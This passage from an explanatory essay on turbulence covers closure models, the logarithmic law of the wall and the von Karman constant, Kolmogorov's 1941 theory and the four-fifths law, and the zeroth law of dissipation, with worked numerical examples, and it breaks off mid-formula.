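The small parameter is the distance between collisions divided by the distance over which the flow changes. For turbulence, the corresponding ratio is the size of the eddies divided by the size of the flow. In a pipe this ratio is close to one, because the eddies that carry most of the momentum are nearly as wide as the pipe. These eddies also last about as long as the mean flow takes to change, and there is no gap in size between them and the smaller eddies.

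The Reynolds number doesn't provide a useful small parameter either. Its inverse is tiny in most turbulent flows, but it multiplies the viscous term, which is linear and causes no closure problem. Treating the nonlinear term as small works only for very slow flows.

Narasimha (1983), in a survey also titled *The turbulence problem*, therefore concluded that no closure in use was "rational", meaning that it becomes more accurate as some limit is approached. A closure without such a limit can't be improved systematically, though it may still work well.

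### Eddy viscosity, mixing length and k-epsilon

In 1877 Joseph Boussinesq supposed that eddies act on the mean flow as molecules do. For a mean flow in one direction whose speed *U* depends only on the distance *y* from a wall, the hypothesis is

$$-\overline{u'v'} = \nu_t\,\frac{dU}{dy},$$

where *u′* and *v′* are the fluctuations along the flow and away from the wall. The eddy viscosity $\nu_t$ replaces the unknown stresses with a single number at each point. It is a property of the flow rather than of the fluid, so someone has to supply it. Xu and Xu (2026), in *Revisit eddy viscosity in pressure-driven wall turbulence at high Reynolds number*, extracted it from simulations of channels and pipes and found peaks of hundreds to thousands of times the ordinary viscosity.

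For a general flow, the hypothesis requires the stresses to line up with the directions in which the mean flow stretches the fluid. Schmitt (2007), in *About Boussinesq's turbulent viscosity hypothesis*, checked this against several sets of experimental and simulated data and found that it almost never holds. The hypothesis does poorly when the flow curves strongly or accelerates rapidly, but it fails even in a straight channel. *Direct Calculation of the Eddy Viscosity Operator in Turbulent Channel Flow* (2021) reports that the stress there depends on the mean rotation of the fluid as well as on its deformation.

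The hypothesis does get the average direction of energy transfer right. Layton proved in *The 1877 Boussinesq conjecture* that fluctuations, averaged over time, take energy from the mean flow, provided the solution stays smooth. An eddy viscosity has the same effect because it acts as friction.

Ludwig Prandtl offered a way to estimate $\nu_t$ in 1925. Suppose that a lump of fluid keeps its momentum over a distance ℓ, the mixing length, before it blends with its surroundings. On arrival its speed differs from theirs by about $\ell\,dU/dy$. If the velocity across the flow fluctuates by a similar amount, then

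$$-\overline{u'v'} = \ell^2\left(\frac{dU}{dy}\right)^2, \qquad \nu_t = \ell^2\left|\frac{dU}{dy}\right| .$$

Near a wall, Prandtl took ℓ proportional to the distance from it, $\ell=\kappa y$, with κ a measured constant, because the wall limits the size of the eddies. Very close to the wall, viscosity damps the eddies, so modellers multiply ℓ by a factor with another fitted constant. At the centre of a pipe, where the mean velocity gradient is zero, the formula for eddy viscosity wrongly gives zero, although the eddies are still mixing the fluid. Every new geometry also needs a new guess for ℓ.

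The k-epsilon model, which dates from the early 1970s, removes that guess. It solves two additional equations, one for the kinetic energy *k* of the fluctuations (per unit mass) and one for the rate ε at which they turn into heat. Only one combination of the two has the dimensions of a viscosity:

$$\nu_t = C_\mu\,\frac{k^2}{\varepsilon} .$$

The equation for *k* follows from the stress equation above, with guesses for the unknown terms. The equation for ε is almost entirely modelled on the one for *k*. The standard version contains five fitted constants, including $C_\mu=0.09$. Xu and Xu obtained 0.06 when they fitted $C_\mu$ to simulated channel and pipe flows, but even with that value the formula did not consistently match the eddy viscosity, especially far from the wall. The model also relies on Boussinesq's hypothesis, so it shares that hypothesis's failures.

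According to ANSYS's *Boussinesq Approach vs. Reynolds Stress Transport Models*, a page from the manual of a widely used flow program, eddy-viscosity models are attractive because they require little computation. One alternative is to solve equations for all six stresses and approximate the third-order averages and the pressure terms instead. Other approaches compute the large eddies and model only the small ones, or train a neural network to supply the stresses.

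### A closure with nothing fitted

Robert Kraichnan published a far more ambitious closure, the direct interaction approximation, in the late 1950s. He considered isotropic turbulence, which has no walls and whose statistics are the same everywhere and in every direction. It has no mean flow, so a theory must predict how velocities at different points and times are correlated.

Kraichnan added a second quantity, the response: how much the velocity changes at a later time if one gives the fluid a tiny extra push now. In a turbulent flow the response is itself random. His key assumption was that it is statistically independent of the velocity, so that

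$$\overline{\hat R\,u\,u} = \overline{\hat R}\;\overline{u\,u} .$$

Kraichnan then expanded both quantities, the correlation and the average response, in powers of the nonlinear term. The series diverge, but he summed whole classes of terms to all orders and kept the simplest contribution that remained. This gave him two equations for the two quantities, with no adjustable constants. In 1964 he solved them numerically for decaying turbulence at a low Reynolds number, with good results.

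Kraichnan's analysis failed at high Reynolds numbers. It gave an energy proportional to $k^{-3/2}$, where *k* now stands for the wavenumber, which is large for small eddies, whereas experiments had converged on $k^{-5/3}$. Over a thousandfold range of eddy sizes, the two exponents lead to energies that differ by a factor of about three. Kraichnan attributed the error to describing velocities at fixed points in space, where a small eddy carried past by a large one looks the same as a real change in the small eddy. He turned to versions that follow the moving fluid, which are much more complicated.

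That verdict may have been too harsh. McComb, who devised a rival closure, reports later calculations at high Reynolds numbers in which the direct interaction approximation came closer to $k^{-5/3}$, and moved towards it even when the calculation started from $k^{-3/2}$. Still, no small parameter justifies the independence assumption, and few engineers or meteorologists have used the theory. Steven Orszag's simpler closure, which has one constant fitted to data, found many more applications.

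### The logarithmic law of the wall

The best-known result about mean turbulent flow needs no closure at all. Consider a smooth wall. The fluid drags on each unit of its area with a stress $\tau_w$, which defines a speed, the friction velocity $u_\tau=\sqrt{\tau_w/\rho}$. Let δ be the width of the flow, for instance the radius of a pipe. The gradient of the mean velocity at a distance *y* from the wall can depend only on $u_\tau$, *y*, ν and δ, and the only relation with consistent dimensions is

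$$\frac{y}{u_\tau}\frac{dU}{dy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{yu_\tau}{\nu},\ \frac{y}{\delta}\right).$$

Now choose *y* much larger than $\nu/u_\tau$, so that viscosity has little direct effect, and much smaller than δ, so that the far side of the flow has little effect either. Suppose that Φ then approaches a constant, and call it 1/κ. Integration gives

$$\frac{U}{u_\tau} = \frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{yu_\tau}{\nu} + B .$$

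The number κ is the von Kármán constant, named after Theodore von Kármán, who published the law in 1930. *B* depends on what happens in the viscous layer next to the wall. Prandtl's mixing length gives the same law if one assumes constant stress near the wall. Nagib (2025), in *Reconsiderations about inner layer of wall-bounded flows*, objects to the mixing-length derivation because in simulations the logarithmic region does not coincide with the region of constant stress. The dimensional argument also relies on an unproved assumption, that Φ approaches a constant instead of, say, growing slowly as a power of $yu_\tau/\nu$. Experiments support this assumption.

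The law turns into a prediction for pipes if one applies it right across the radius *R*, which is only slightly wrong. The average speed over the cross-section is then

$$U_b = u_\tau\left[\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\frac{Ru_\tau}{\nu} + B - \frac{3}{2\kappa}\right].$$

The garden pipe is 3 m long and 2.5 cm across, and is fed at two atmospheres. If wall friction balances the pressure, $\tau_w$ is the pressure times *R* divided by twice the length, or about 420 N/m², and $u_\tau$ is 0.65 m/s. With κ = 0.40 and *B* = 5.0, the predicted speed is 15 m/s. Allowing for the pressure needed to set the water moving reduces this to about 12 m/s. Laminar theory gave 1,400 m/s and the real speed is about 10 m/s, so two measured constants and a dimensional argument have removed almost all of the error.

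### Is the von Kármán constant a constant?

For decades textbooks gave κ as 0.41. *Revisiting the quest for a universal log-law* (2017) attributes this partly to the narrow range of Reynolds numbers in experiments and partly to the Clauser chart, a popular method of data analysis. The Clauser chart finds the wall friction by assuming the logarithmic law with a standard κ, so it could hardly have revealed a different value.

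Published values now run from about 0.35 to 0.44. Aguiar Ferreira and Ganapathisubramani (2026) list dozens of them in *Generalised least squares approach for estimation of the log-law parameters*. One experiment in a high-pressure pipe at Princeton yielded 0.436, with a stated uncertainty of 0.002, but another group analysed the same data and got 0.39.

One reason for the spread is that the law applies only in a thin layer. Suppose the one-metre object in the 10 m/s wind is a flat plate. Standard friction formulas give a friction velocity of about 0.45 m/s near its rear edge and a layer of slowed air 25 mm thick. By a common criterion, the logarithmic region extends from 2.7 to 3.8 mm above the surface. The friction Reynolds number, $\delta u_\tau/\nu$, is only about 750. Heinz (2024), in *The universality of the law of the wall*, estimates that a strictly logarithmic profile appears only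 at friction Reynolds numbers above 20,000 in channels, 63,000 in pipes and 80,000 over flat plates. The largest pipe simulation that Xu and Xu used reaches 12,000.

In 2008 Hassan Nagib and Kapil Chauhan argued that κ varies between flows, with values of 0.37 in channels, 0.384 over flat plates and 0.41 in pipes. But *On the logarithmic region in wall turbulence* (2013) found that a single law, with κ near 0.39, fit data at friction Reynolds numbers from 20,000 to 600,000 within experimental error. Some of those data came from the wind near the ground.

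Much of the later argument concerns a correction for pressure. Pressure drives the flow in pipes and channels but not over a flat plate, and both camps accept that it adds a linear term to the gradient:

$$\frac{y}{u_\tau}\frac{dU}{dy} = \frac{1}{\kappa} + S\,\frac{y}{\delta} .$$

Paolo Luchini fixed *S* by theory at 1 for channels, 2 for pipes and 0 for flat plates, and obtained κ = 0.392 for all three. Monkewitz and Nagib (2023), in *The hunt for the Kármán "constant" revisited*, fitted *S* along with κ and got an *S* of 1.15 for channels and 2.5 for pipes. These modest changes moved κ to 0.417 for channels and 0.433 for pipes, while flat plates stayed at 0.384. Heinz, who favours a universal 0.40, objects that their formula describes the outer part of the flow and cannot determine a constant of the near-wall region.

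In 2025 Nagib partly accepted this. In his revised model, the layer near the wall is purely logarithmic, with a universal κ between 0.38 and 0.39, while the coefficient further out depends on the pressure gradient. The dimensional argument applies only when *y* is much smaller than δ, so the inner value is the relevant one.

Measurements may be unable to settle the remaining disagreement over κ. Using artificial data with realistic errors, Aguiar Ferreira and Ganapathisubramani found that the best instruments can determine κ to no better than 2 per cent, and that most published uncertainties are too small. Errors in κ and *B* are also correlated, in much the same pattern that Nagib and Chauhan had offered as evidence of real variation. A 2 per cent error makes 0.384 and 0.392 indistinguishable. It also makes the theoretical predictions harder to test. These include 0.372 from an approximate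 treatment of the Navier-Stokes equations in 1986, 0.382 from the golden ratio, and 1/e, or 0.368, from a paper of 2026. On present evidence, a common value of 0.38 to 0.40 near smooth walls seems likely, but nobody has derived it rigorously.

When pressure rises strongly along the flow, as it does towards the rear of a wing, the logarithmic region shrinks and eventually disappears, so the law no longer applies. *Revisiting the mixing length scaling in pressure-gradient turbulent boundary layers* (2026) locates the point of breakdown and calls the origin of the law an open question. For milder cases, *Log-linear law of the mean streamwise velocity in turbulent boundary layers* (2026) adds a linear term to the law and keeps κ at 0.41, whereas a plain logarithmic fit would make κ appear to change.

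In October 2026, Hulse, Salehin and colleagues reported a very different κ in *A nonclassical law of the wall in superfluid helium-4*. They drove liquid helium through a square pipe at about 2 degrees above absolute zero, where it behaves as a mixture of a viscous fluid and a frictionless one. By tracking thin lines of tagged molecules, they found a clear logarithmic profile, but with κ = 0.17. The value hardly changed as the viscous share of the mixture rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Helium in this state does not obey the ordinary Navier-Stokes equations, so the result doesn't count against a universal κ in air and water. But it suggests that the logarithm follows from very general conditions, while its coefficient depends on how the fluid transfers momentum.

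### Designing with closures nobody has derived

Engineers can design working pipes and aircraft with these models partly because the models have to get very little right. In a pipe or a thin layer along a wing, only one of the six stresses has much effect on the mean velocity. Boussinesq's formula wrongly makes the fluctuations equally strong in all three directions there, but this error hardly affects the drag.

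The models also rely a good deal on measurement. *On the Karman constant* (2010) notes that the logarithmic law is at the core of the most widely used engineering models of flow near surfaces. Modellers choose the other constants to reproduce a set of well-measured flows, so a calculation for a similar flow is closer to interpolation than to prediction from first principles.

Even the dispute over κ makes little difference at ordinary scales, because an experiment that gives a higher κ also gives a higher *B*. For the same wall friction in the garden pipe, the speed predicted with κ = 0.384 and *B* = 4.17 is within 2 per cent of the speed predicted with κ = 0.436 and *B* = 6.15. At a friction Reynolds number of a million, the gap grows to about 5 per cent, or about 11 per cent in drag at the same speed.

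The model may be wrong in flows unlike those used to fit it, such as air that separates from a wing or swirls through a turbine. It still gives an answer there, but no estimate of its error, so designers go back to the wind tunnel. Narasimha pointed out that even in the simple case of a turbulent pipe, where engineers know the pressure loss very well, every calculation of it relies at some stage on experiments with pipes.

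## What did Kolmogorov explain in 1941?

A closure has to account for the large eddies, which differ from one flow to the next. In 1941 Andrey Kolmogorov, a mathematician in Moscow, published a theory of only the small eddies, which he expected to be alike in every flow. Physicists call this theory K41.

### The energy cascade

The picture behind the theory goes back to Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who tried to calculate the weather by hand during the First World War. His 1922 book about the attempt contains a verse in which "big whorls have little whorls that feed on their velocity", and so on down to viscosity. The European Geophysical Society credits the book with first suggesting that such cascades drive the motion of the atmosphere.

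A pump, the wind or an obstacle sets up large eddies. These are unstable and break up into smaller ones, which break up in turn, and each generation receives the kinetic energy of the one before. This transfer is called the energy cascade. An eddy of size ℓ, across which the velocity varies by *v*, has a Reynolds number $v\ell/\nu$. For the largest eddies this number is so high that they lose almost no energy to friction. It falls with each generation until, at about one, friction turns the energy into heat and no smaller eddies form.

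A rough calculation gives the speed of the eddies. An eddy has a kinetic energy of about $v^2$ per unit mass and breaks up in about the time it takes to turn over, $\ell/v$, so it passes on energy at a rate of about $v^3/\ell$. In a steady flow, energy does not pile up at any size. The rate must therefore be the same for every generation, and it must equal ε, the dissipation rate per unit mass:

$$\frac{v^3}{\ell}\approx\varepsilon, \qquad v\approx(\varepsilon\ell)^{1/3}.$$

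In air flowing at 10 m/s past a one-metre object, the largest eddies lose energy at a rate of $\varepsilon\approx U^3/L = 1{,}000$ m²/s³, or a kilowatt per kilogram. Experiments broadly support leaving viscosity out of this estimate. The velocity then varies by about 4.6 m/s across an eddy of 10 cm, 2.2 m/s across one of 1 cm and 1 m/s across one of 1 mm. Smaller eddies are slower but turn over sooner. The largest take about 0.1 s, and those of 1 mm about 0.001 s. If each generation of eddies is half the size of the last, the turnover times add up to less than 0.3 s, however many generations there are.

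Kolmogorov described the same process in a footnote, without citing Richardson. Falkovich reports in *The Russian school*, a history of Russian work on turbulence, that Kolmogorov did not know of Richardson's cascade at the time, although his student Alexander Obukhov did. Kolmogorov later recalled that he saw little hope of a pure, closed theory and looked for hypotheses in other people's measurements, which he studied for half a year on the floor of his apartment.

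### What Kolmogorov assumed

Kolmogorov's first paper, *The Local Structure of Turbulence in Incompressible Viscous Fluid* (1941, reprinted in English in 1991), deals with the difference in velocity between two points a distance *r* apart. A large eddy carries two nearby points along at almost the same velocity, so subtracting one velocity from the other removes most of the large eddy's influence and leaves the effect of smaller ones.

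Kolmogorov assumed that at very high Reynolds numbers, away from walls and at distances much smaller than the large eddies, the statistics of these differences are the same at every place, at every moment and in every direction. This assumption is called local isotropy. Eddies break up chaotically, so after enough generations the small ones should retain no trace of large-scale features such as the axis of a pipe or the top and bottom of a chimney plume. He wrote that such a general proposition "cannot be rigorously proved", and offered the cascade only as a reason to believe it.

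He then supposed that the statistics depend only on ε and the viscosity ν. If *r* is also much larger than the smallest eddies, he supposed that the statistics depend on ε alone. Physicists call this intermediate range of sizes the inertial range.

Friction does nothing in the inertial range. The important quantity there is the rate at which energy passes through the range, which equals the dissipation rate ε only because energy is conserved. *The Kolmogorov 1962 theory* (2021) calls the usual talk of dissipation in this range "a potent source of confusion".

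### What follows from the units

The rest of the first paper is largely dimensional analysis, the method that also gives the logarithmic law of the wall. The units of ε are m²/s³ and those of ν are m²/s. For $\nu^a\varepsilon^b$ to be a length, the metres require $2a+2b=1$ and the seconds require $a+3b=0$, so $a=3/4$ and $b=-1/4$. The only length available is

$$\eta=\left(\frac{\nu^3}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/4},$$

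now called the Kolmogorov length, which gives the size of the smallest eddies. The same two quantities give a velocity, $(\nu\varepsilon)^{1/4}$. An eddy with this size and velocity has a Reynolds number of exactly one, as the cascade picture requires.

In the flow past the one-metre object, the smallest eddies have a size η of 0.043 mm and a velocity of 0.35 m/s. The largest eddies are about 23,000 times as large, a ratio equal to $\mathrm{Re}^{3/4}$. The estimate of ε is probably too high, because eddies are slower than the stream that makes them. But η is inversely proportional to the fourth root of ε, so even if ε were ten times smaller, η would still be under 0.1 mm.

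Now let δ*u* be the difference between the velocities at the two points, measured along the line that joins them. The average of its *p*-th power is the structure function of order *p*, written $S_p(r)$. In the inertial range $S_2$ can depend only on ε and *r*, and the only combination with units of m²/s² is

$$S_2(r)=C\,(\varepsilon r)^{2/3}.$$

This is the two-thirds law. The same reasoning applies to every power:

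$$S_p(r)=C_p\,(\varepsilon r)^{p/3}.$$

The power of *r* is the scaling exponent $\zeta_p$, so K41 predicts $\zeta_p=p/3$.

In a smooth flow, halving the distance between two nearby points halves the difference in their velocities. In the inertial range, it reduces the typical difference by only 21 per cent. Velocity gradients therefore get steeper at smaller distances, until friction smooths the flow near η.

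Frisch and Orszag instead derive the exponent from a symmetry. Without viscosity, the equations still hold if one multiplies every length by λ, every velocity by $\lambda^h$ and every time by $\lambda^{1-h}$, for any exponent *h*. But this multiplies the rate at which energy passes down the cascade, $v^3/\ell$, by $\lambda^{3h-1}$, so the rate is the same at every size only if *h* is 1/3.

The theory also predicts how kinetic energy is divided among eddies of different sizes. Let $E(k)\,dk$ be the kinetic energy per unit mass in waves with wavenumbers between *k* and $k+dk$, where *k* is 2π divided by the wavelength. *E* has units of m³/s², so in the inertial range

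$$E(k)=C_K\,\varepsilon^{2/3}k^{-5/3}.$$

This is the two-thirds law in another form, since a Fourier transform turns one into the other. Obukhov derived it differently, by writing an equation for the energy at each wavenumber, closing it with an assumption about how larger eddies strain smaller ones, and solving it. According to Falkovich, Kolmogorov expected a power law by the end of 1939 but had not found the exponent. Kolmogorov gave Obukhov the problem the next year, and when they compared results two weeks later, they had the same answer. The war kept their work from the rest of the world, and Werner Heisenberg, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and Lars Onsager rederived the spectrum.

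### The four-fifths law

Kolmogorov's *Dissipation of Energy in the Locally Isotropic Turbulence* (1941, reprinted in English in 1991) derives its result from the Navier-Stokes equations themselves. None of those three found this result.

In 1938 Theodore von Kármán and Leslie Howarth had taken the equation of motion at one point, multiplied it by the velocity at another, added the same expression with the points exchanged, and averaged. In isotropic turbulence the pressure terms cancel. Kolmogorov rewrote the result in terms of velocity differences. For distances much smaller than the large eddies it becomes

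$$4\varepsilon+\frac{dS_3}{dr}+\frac{4}{r}S_3 = 6\nu\left(\frac{d^2S_2}{dr^2}+\frac{4}{r}\frac{dS_2}{dr}\right).$$

Multiplying by $r^4$ turns this into

$$\frac{d}{dr}\left[r^4\left(6\nu\frac{dS_2}{dr}-S_3\right)\right]=4\varepsilon r^4 .$$

The integral of $4r^4$ is $\tfrac45 r^5$, and both terms in the inner brackets are zero at *r* = 0, so

$$6\nu\frac{dS_2}{dr}-S_3=\frac45\,\varepsilon r .$$

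The first term is the effect of friction. If the two-thirds law holds with *C* near 2, as measurements suggest, friction accounts for about 15 per cent of the right-hand side at a distance of 1 mm in the running example, and for less than 1 per cent at 1 cm. Dropping it leaves

$$S_3(r)=-\frac45\,\varepsilon r .$$

In the inertial range, the equation gives the third-order average directly because the second-order average contributes negligibly to it. The closure problem doesn't prevent this, since Kolmogorov wasn't trying to solve for the second-order average.

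The minus sign means that the largest velocity differences tend to occur between points that are approaching each other. Reversing every velocity would change the sign of $S_3$, so the sign also indicates which way energy moves through the cascade. Ecke describes the law as a statement of energy conservation, in which $S_3$ indirectly measures the flow of energy from one size to the next.

The 4/5 law requires that the turbulence be locally isotropic and close to steady, that *r* lie well inside the inertial range, and that ε not vanish too quickly as the viscosity goes to zero. But it doesn't require the assumption that ε alone determines the statistics. *A sufficient condition for the Kolmogorov 4/5 law for stationary martingale solutions* (2018) notes that physicists regard it as an exact law of turbulence.

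Mathematicians have proved the law only for special flows or under extra assumptions. The 2018 paper proves it for randomly forced flows, given a weak assumption about dissipation. *Kolmogorov 4/5 law for the forced 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2023) proves a version for one specially constructed family of solutions. Drivas (2026), in *Mathematical Theorems on Turbulence*, proves it for smooth solutions with a smooth force, provided that the velocity fields converge in a suitable average sense as the viscosity goes to zero. This proof doesn't need an average over many repetitions of a flow, but no one has shown that typical turbulent flows meet its condition. Drivas also quotes the mathematician Yakov Sinai's recollection that Kolmogorov considered his theory purely phenomenological and never expected it to have a mathematical framework.

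### Why the two-thirds law is less secure

In the same paper Kolmogorov tried to get from the four-fifths law to the two-thirds law. The ratio $S=S_3/S_2^{3/2}$, called the skewness, measures how lopsided the distribution of velocity differences is. He called it "natural to assume" that *S* is the same throughout the inertial range, and it then follows that

$$S_2=\left(-\frac{4}{5S}\right)^{2/3}(\varepsilon r)^{2/3}.$$

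Nobody has derived that assumption from the equations, and it fails for the Burgers equation, which is the one-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation without pressure. At low viscosity its solutions develop shocks, where the velocity drops abruptly. The chance that a shock lies between two points is proportional to *r*, and the size of the drop does not depend on *r*, so $S_2$, $S_3$ and all higher structure functions grow in proportion to *r*. This agrees with K41 for $S_3$ but not for $S_2$, where K41 predicts an exponent of 2/3 instead of 1. *Weak and strong versions of the Kolmogorov 4/5-law for stochastic Burgers equation* (2022) proves an analogue of the four-fifths law for this equation and shows that the third-order average is the only one with a universal form. A law of the four-fifths type can therefore hold exactly in a system where the rest of K41 is wrong.

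Drivas identifies averaging as the weak step in the theory. If the cube of the velocity difference is about $\varepsilon r$ at each place, then its *p*-th power is about $(\varepsilon r)^{p/3}$, and K41 replaces the average of $\varepsilon^{p/3}$ with the *p*/3 power of the average ε. The two are equal when *p* is 3, but not in general. For example, if all the dissipation takes place in half of the fluid, at twice the average rate, the true average is 0.79 times the K41 value for *p* = 2 and twice the K41 value for *p* = 6.

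Unevenness of this kind would change only the constants if it were the same at all distances, but it would change the exponents if it grew at smaller distances. Later measurements found that the exponents do differ from *p*/3, especially for large *p*. Falkovich suggests that the predicted spectrum still holds because it depends on *p* = 2, which is close to the value for which the theory is exact.

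### Testing the spectrum

Kolmogorov made the first comparison himself, using wind-tunnel measurements that Hugh Dryden and colleagues published in 1937. The air in the tunnel passed through a grid of bars, which left nearly isotropic turbulence downstream. Dryden's grids had openings roughly 2.5, 8 and 13 cm wide, and Kolmogorov used data taken behind each grid at a distance of 40 times the width of its openings.

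He needed a prediction without an adjustable constant. Because a parcel of fluid keeps its volume, the mean square velocity difference at right angles to the line between two points follows from the one along it:

$$S_\perp=S_2+\frac r2\,\frac{dS_2}{dr}.$$

If $S_2$ grows as $r^{2/3}$, the ratio of the two is 4/3. The measured ratio was 1.28, which Kolmogorov considered close enough given the accuracy of the experiment. The test is imprecise, since a ratio of 1.28 corresponds to an exponent of 0.56 rather than 0.67. He had probably also studied these data while forming his hypotheses. The instruments could not measure the smallest eddies, so he could not check what happens near η.

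A better test needed a much higher Reynolds number, which would widen the inertial range. Harold Grant, Robert Stewart and Anthony Moilliet found such a flow in a tidal channel in British Columbia. They worked for a Canadian naval laboratory, where they had built a probe to measure submarine wakes. *The Study of Mixing in the Ocean* (Gregg, 1991) describes the probe as a heated platinum film, insulated from the seawater by a thin coat of quartz. Faster water carries away more heat, so the speed can be calculated from the heat loss. The wakes died out so quickly that the method was a poor way to find submarines, and the group turned to turbulence.

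For *Turbulence spectra from a tidal channel* (1962), Grant, Stewart and Moilliet mounted their probe on an underwater vehicle, isolated it from vibration, and added a water jet to clear away biological debris. A ship towed the vehicle through a channel 100 m deep with a current of 1 m/s, giving a Reynolds number of about 10⁸. The largest eddies pushed the ship around, so the team could not measure them reliably. At smaller sizes, the spectrum followed $k^{-5/3}$ over several decades of wavenumber. Frisch and Orszag put the range at more than three decades. That is wide enough to exclude the $k^{-3/2}$ spectrum of Kraichnan's closure.

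The dissipation rate in the channel was between 2 and 60 milliwatts per cubic metre, or at most 0.00006 m²/s³. The spectrum fell below the power law at wavelengths between about 1 and 3 cm. These wavelengths are roughly 30 times the Kolmogorov length, so friction begins to weaken eddies well before they reach the smallest size. Grant and colleagues also published a value for the constant in the spectrum.

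Most other tests use a fixed probe, such as a thin heated wire, which records the velocity at one point over time. To convert times into distances, experimenters assume that the flow carries eddies past the probe faster than they can change, so that $r=Ut$, where $U$ is the mean flow speed. Pandit, Perlekar and Ray (2009), in *Statistical Properties of Turbulence*, note that the fluctuations must be much slower than the mean flow for this to work. At 10 m/s, an eddy 1 mm across passes the wire in a ten-thousandth of a second. Pandit and colleagues report good agreement with $k^{-5/3}$ across a wide range of experiments. Ecke shows an example from a jet with a Reynolds number of only about 24,000.

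A simulation gives the velocity at every point, so it doesn't need the conversion from time to distance, but its inertial range is short. In 2003 a simulation with 4,096 points along each side of a box reached a Reynolds number of about 10⁵, and its inertial range covered about one and a half decades of eddy sizes by Ecke's count. Ecke reports that simulations, like experiments, agree with Kolmogorov's spectrum to within their uncertainty.

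Drivas reproduces simulation data in which $-S_3/(\varepsilon r)$ stays close to 4/5 over a limited range of distances. Since the four-fifths law follows from the equations the simulation solves, this agreement mainly shows that the simulated flow meets the law's conditions. The spectrum is a more informative test because no one has derived it from the equations.

### What K41 explains and leaves out

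K41 explains why a tidal channel, an air jet and a wind tunnel have the same spectrum at small sizes. Each drives its large eddies differently, but the cascade erases those differences, so the small eddies depend on the driving only through ε. Given ε and the viscosity, the theory also predicts where the spectrum should end.

K41 does not predict the constants *C* and $C_K$, because dimensional analysis cannot determine a pure number. Even the exponent depends on the similarity assumption, so K41 explains the spectrum without deriving it from the equations of motion.

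The theory also leaves out the large eddies, which contain most of the energy. If the power law held from the largest size down, eddies less than a tenth of that size would hold only about a fifth of the energy. The large eddies also carry most of the momentum, so K41 doesn't predict the Reynolds stress or the drag on a pipe. Kolmogorov treated that problem separately in January 1942, when he presented a closed set of equations for the large-scale flow in Kazan. The equations were partly empirical, like the later k-epsilon model. Falkovich notes that engineers found many uses for models of this type once computers arrived.

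K41 also doesn't explain how one eddy passes its energy to another. Its dimensional argument doesn't require energy to move to smaller eddies. In a soap film, where the flow is nearly two-dimensional, energy moves from small eddies to large ones, and Pandit and colleagues report that the spectrum in that range is again $k^{-5/3}$. The third-order structure function does distinguish the two directions, because it is positive when energy moves to larger eddies.

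## Why does turbulence dissipate energy even when viscosity is almost zero?

Kolmogorov's theory takes the dissipation rate ε as given. The estimate used for the air behind the one-metre object, $\varepsilon\approx U^3/L$, does not contain the viscosity. This is odd, because friction is the only thing in the Navier-Stokes equations that turns kinetic energy into heat. The estimate rests on an observation that physicists call the zeroth law of turbulence: as the Reynolds number grows, the dimensionless dissipation rate

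$$D=\frac{\varepsilon L}{U^3}$$

tends to a constant greater than zero.

### How steeper gradients make up for lower viscosity

Averaged over the flow, the dissipation rate is

$$\varepsilon=\nu\,\overline{|\nabla\mathbf u|^2},$$

where $|\nabla\mathbf u|^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the velocity gradients. If the air's velocity changed only gradually over the whole metre, its gradients would be about *U/L*, or 10 per second. Then ε would be 0.0015 m²/s³ and *D* would be 1/Re. The zeroth law gives about 1,000 m²/s³ instead, which requires typical gradients of about 8,000 per second. If the viscosity were four times lower, the gradients would have to be twice as steep.

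The one-dimensional Burgers equation shows how this can happen. A steady shock across which the velocity drops by Δ has the form

$$u=-\frac{\Delta}{2}\tanh\frac{\Delta\,x}{4\nu}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \nu\int\left(\frac{du}{dx}\right)^2dx=\frac{\Delta^3}{12}.$$

Halving the viscosity makes the shock half as thick and its gradient twice as steep. The squared gradient is then four times as large, but it is multiplied by half the viscosity and covers half the width, so the heat produced stays the same. No one has a comparable solution for three-dimensional turbulence, and *Extreme flows* (2026) still classes the zeroth law as an empirical result.

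### Evidence from grids, disks and pipes

Geoffrey Taylor argued in 1917 that three-dimensional turbulence could dissipate energy in a fluid of "infinitesimal viscosity", and he proposed the formula in 1935. Hugh Dryden, whose earlier data Kolmogorov had used, tested it in 1943 on turbulence decaying behind a grid. Eyink (2024), in *Onsager's "Ideal Turbulence" Theory*, gives the constant from Dryden's data as 0.2056, where *U* is the typical velocity fluctuation along the stream and *L* is the size of the large eddies. The number depends on how one defines *U* and *L*, so the test is whether it stays the same as the Reynolds number rises. In 1984, Katepalli Sreenivasan combined experiments with several kinds of grid to provide the first systematic evidence that it does.

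Drag gives a simpler test. The drag coefficient of an object is

$$C_D=\frac{F}{\tfrac12\rho AU^2},$$

where *F* is the drag force and *A* the frontal area. Holding the object still in the stream takes energy from the flow at a rate *FU*, and this energy ends up as heat in the wake. If $C_D$ is constant, the rate is $\tfrac12C_D\rho AU^3$, whatever the viscosity. In the 1920s experimenters measured the drag on a circular disk facing the flow at Reynolds numbers up to about 5 million. They found an essentially constant coefficient over four decades, according to *Beyond chaos*. A disk one metre across has a drag coefficient of about 1.1, so in a 10 m/s wind it takes about 500 watts from the air. It would take the same 500 watts from a gas of equal density and one-fifth the viscosity.

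The law fails in smooth pipes. Johann Nikuradse found in 1933 that the dimensionless friction in a smooth pipe keeps falling slowly as the Reynolds number rises. When he glued sand grains to the wall, the friction levelled off at a value that depended on the size of the grains. The logarithmic law of the wall predicts the slow decline in smooth pipes. For the garden pipe, it implies that a hundredfold rise in the friction Reynolds number cuts *D* by slightly more than half. Roughness stops the decline because each bump has a small wake and so resists the flow much as the disk does. Antoine de Chézy had noticed the effect of roughness in the eighteenth century, Eyink reports, when he attributed seasonal changes in the drag of Paris's canals to algae and moss. Experiments on flow between rotating cylinders show the same contrast between smooth and ridged walls.

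### Does the law hold without walls?

Researchers usually simulate turbulence in a periodic box, where fluid leaving through one side re-enters from the opposite side, and they apply a force to stir the large eddies. Eyink judges the simulations published in 1998 and 2003 to be consistent with a constant *D*, but no data can rule out a very slow decline.

Iyer, Drivas and colleagues (2025), in *Whither the Zeroth Law of Turbulence?*, looked for such a decline with the help of a theorem. They measured the average of $|\delta\mathbf u|^3$, the cubed size of the velocity difference between two points. Unlike the structure function in Kolmogorov's four-fifths law, this average includes no negative values that cancel positive ones, so that law does not fix its exponent at 1. If it stays below a fixed multiple of $r^{\zeta_3}$ at every Reynolds number, then

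$$D\le \text{constant}\times\mathrm{Re}^{-3(\zeta_3-1)/(3+\zeta_3)} .$$

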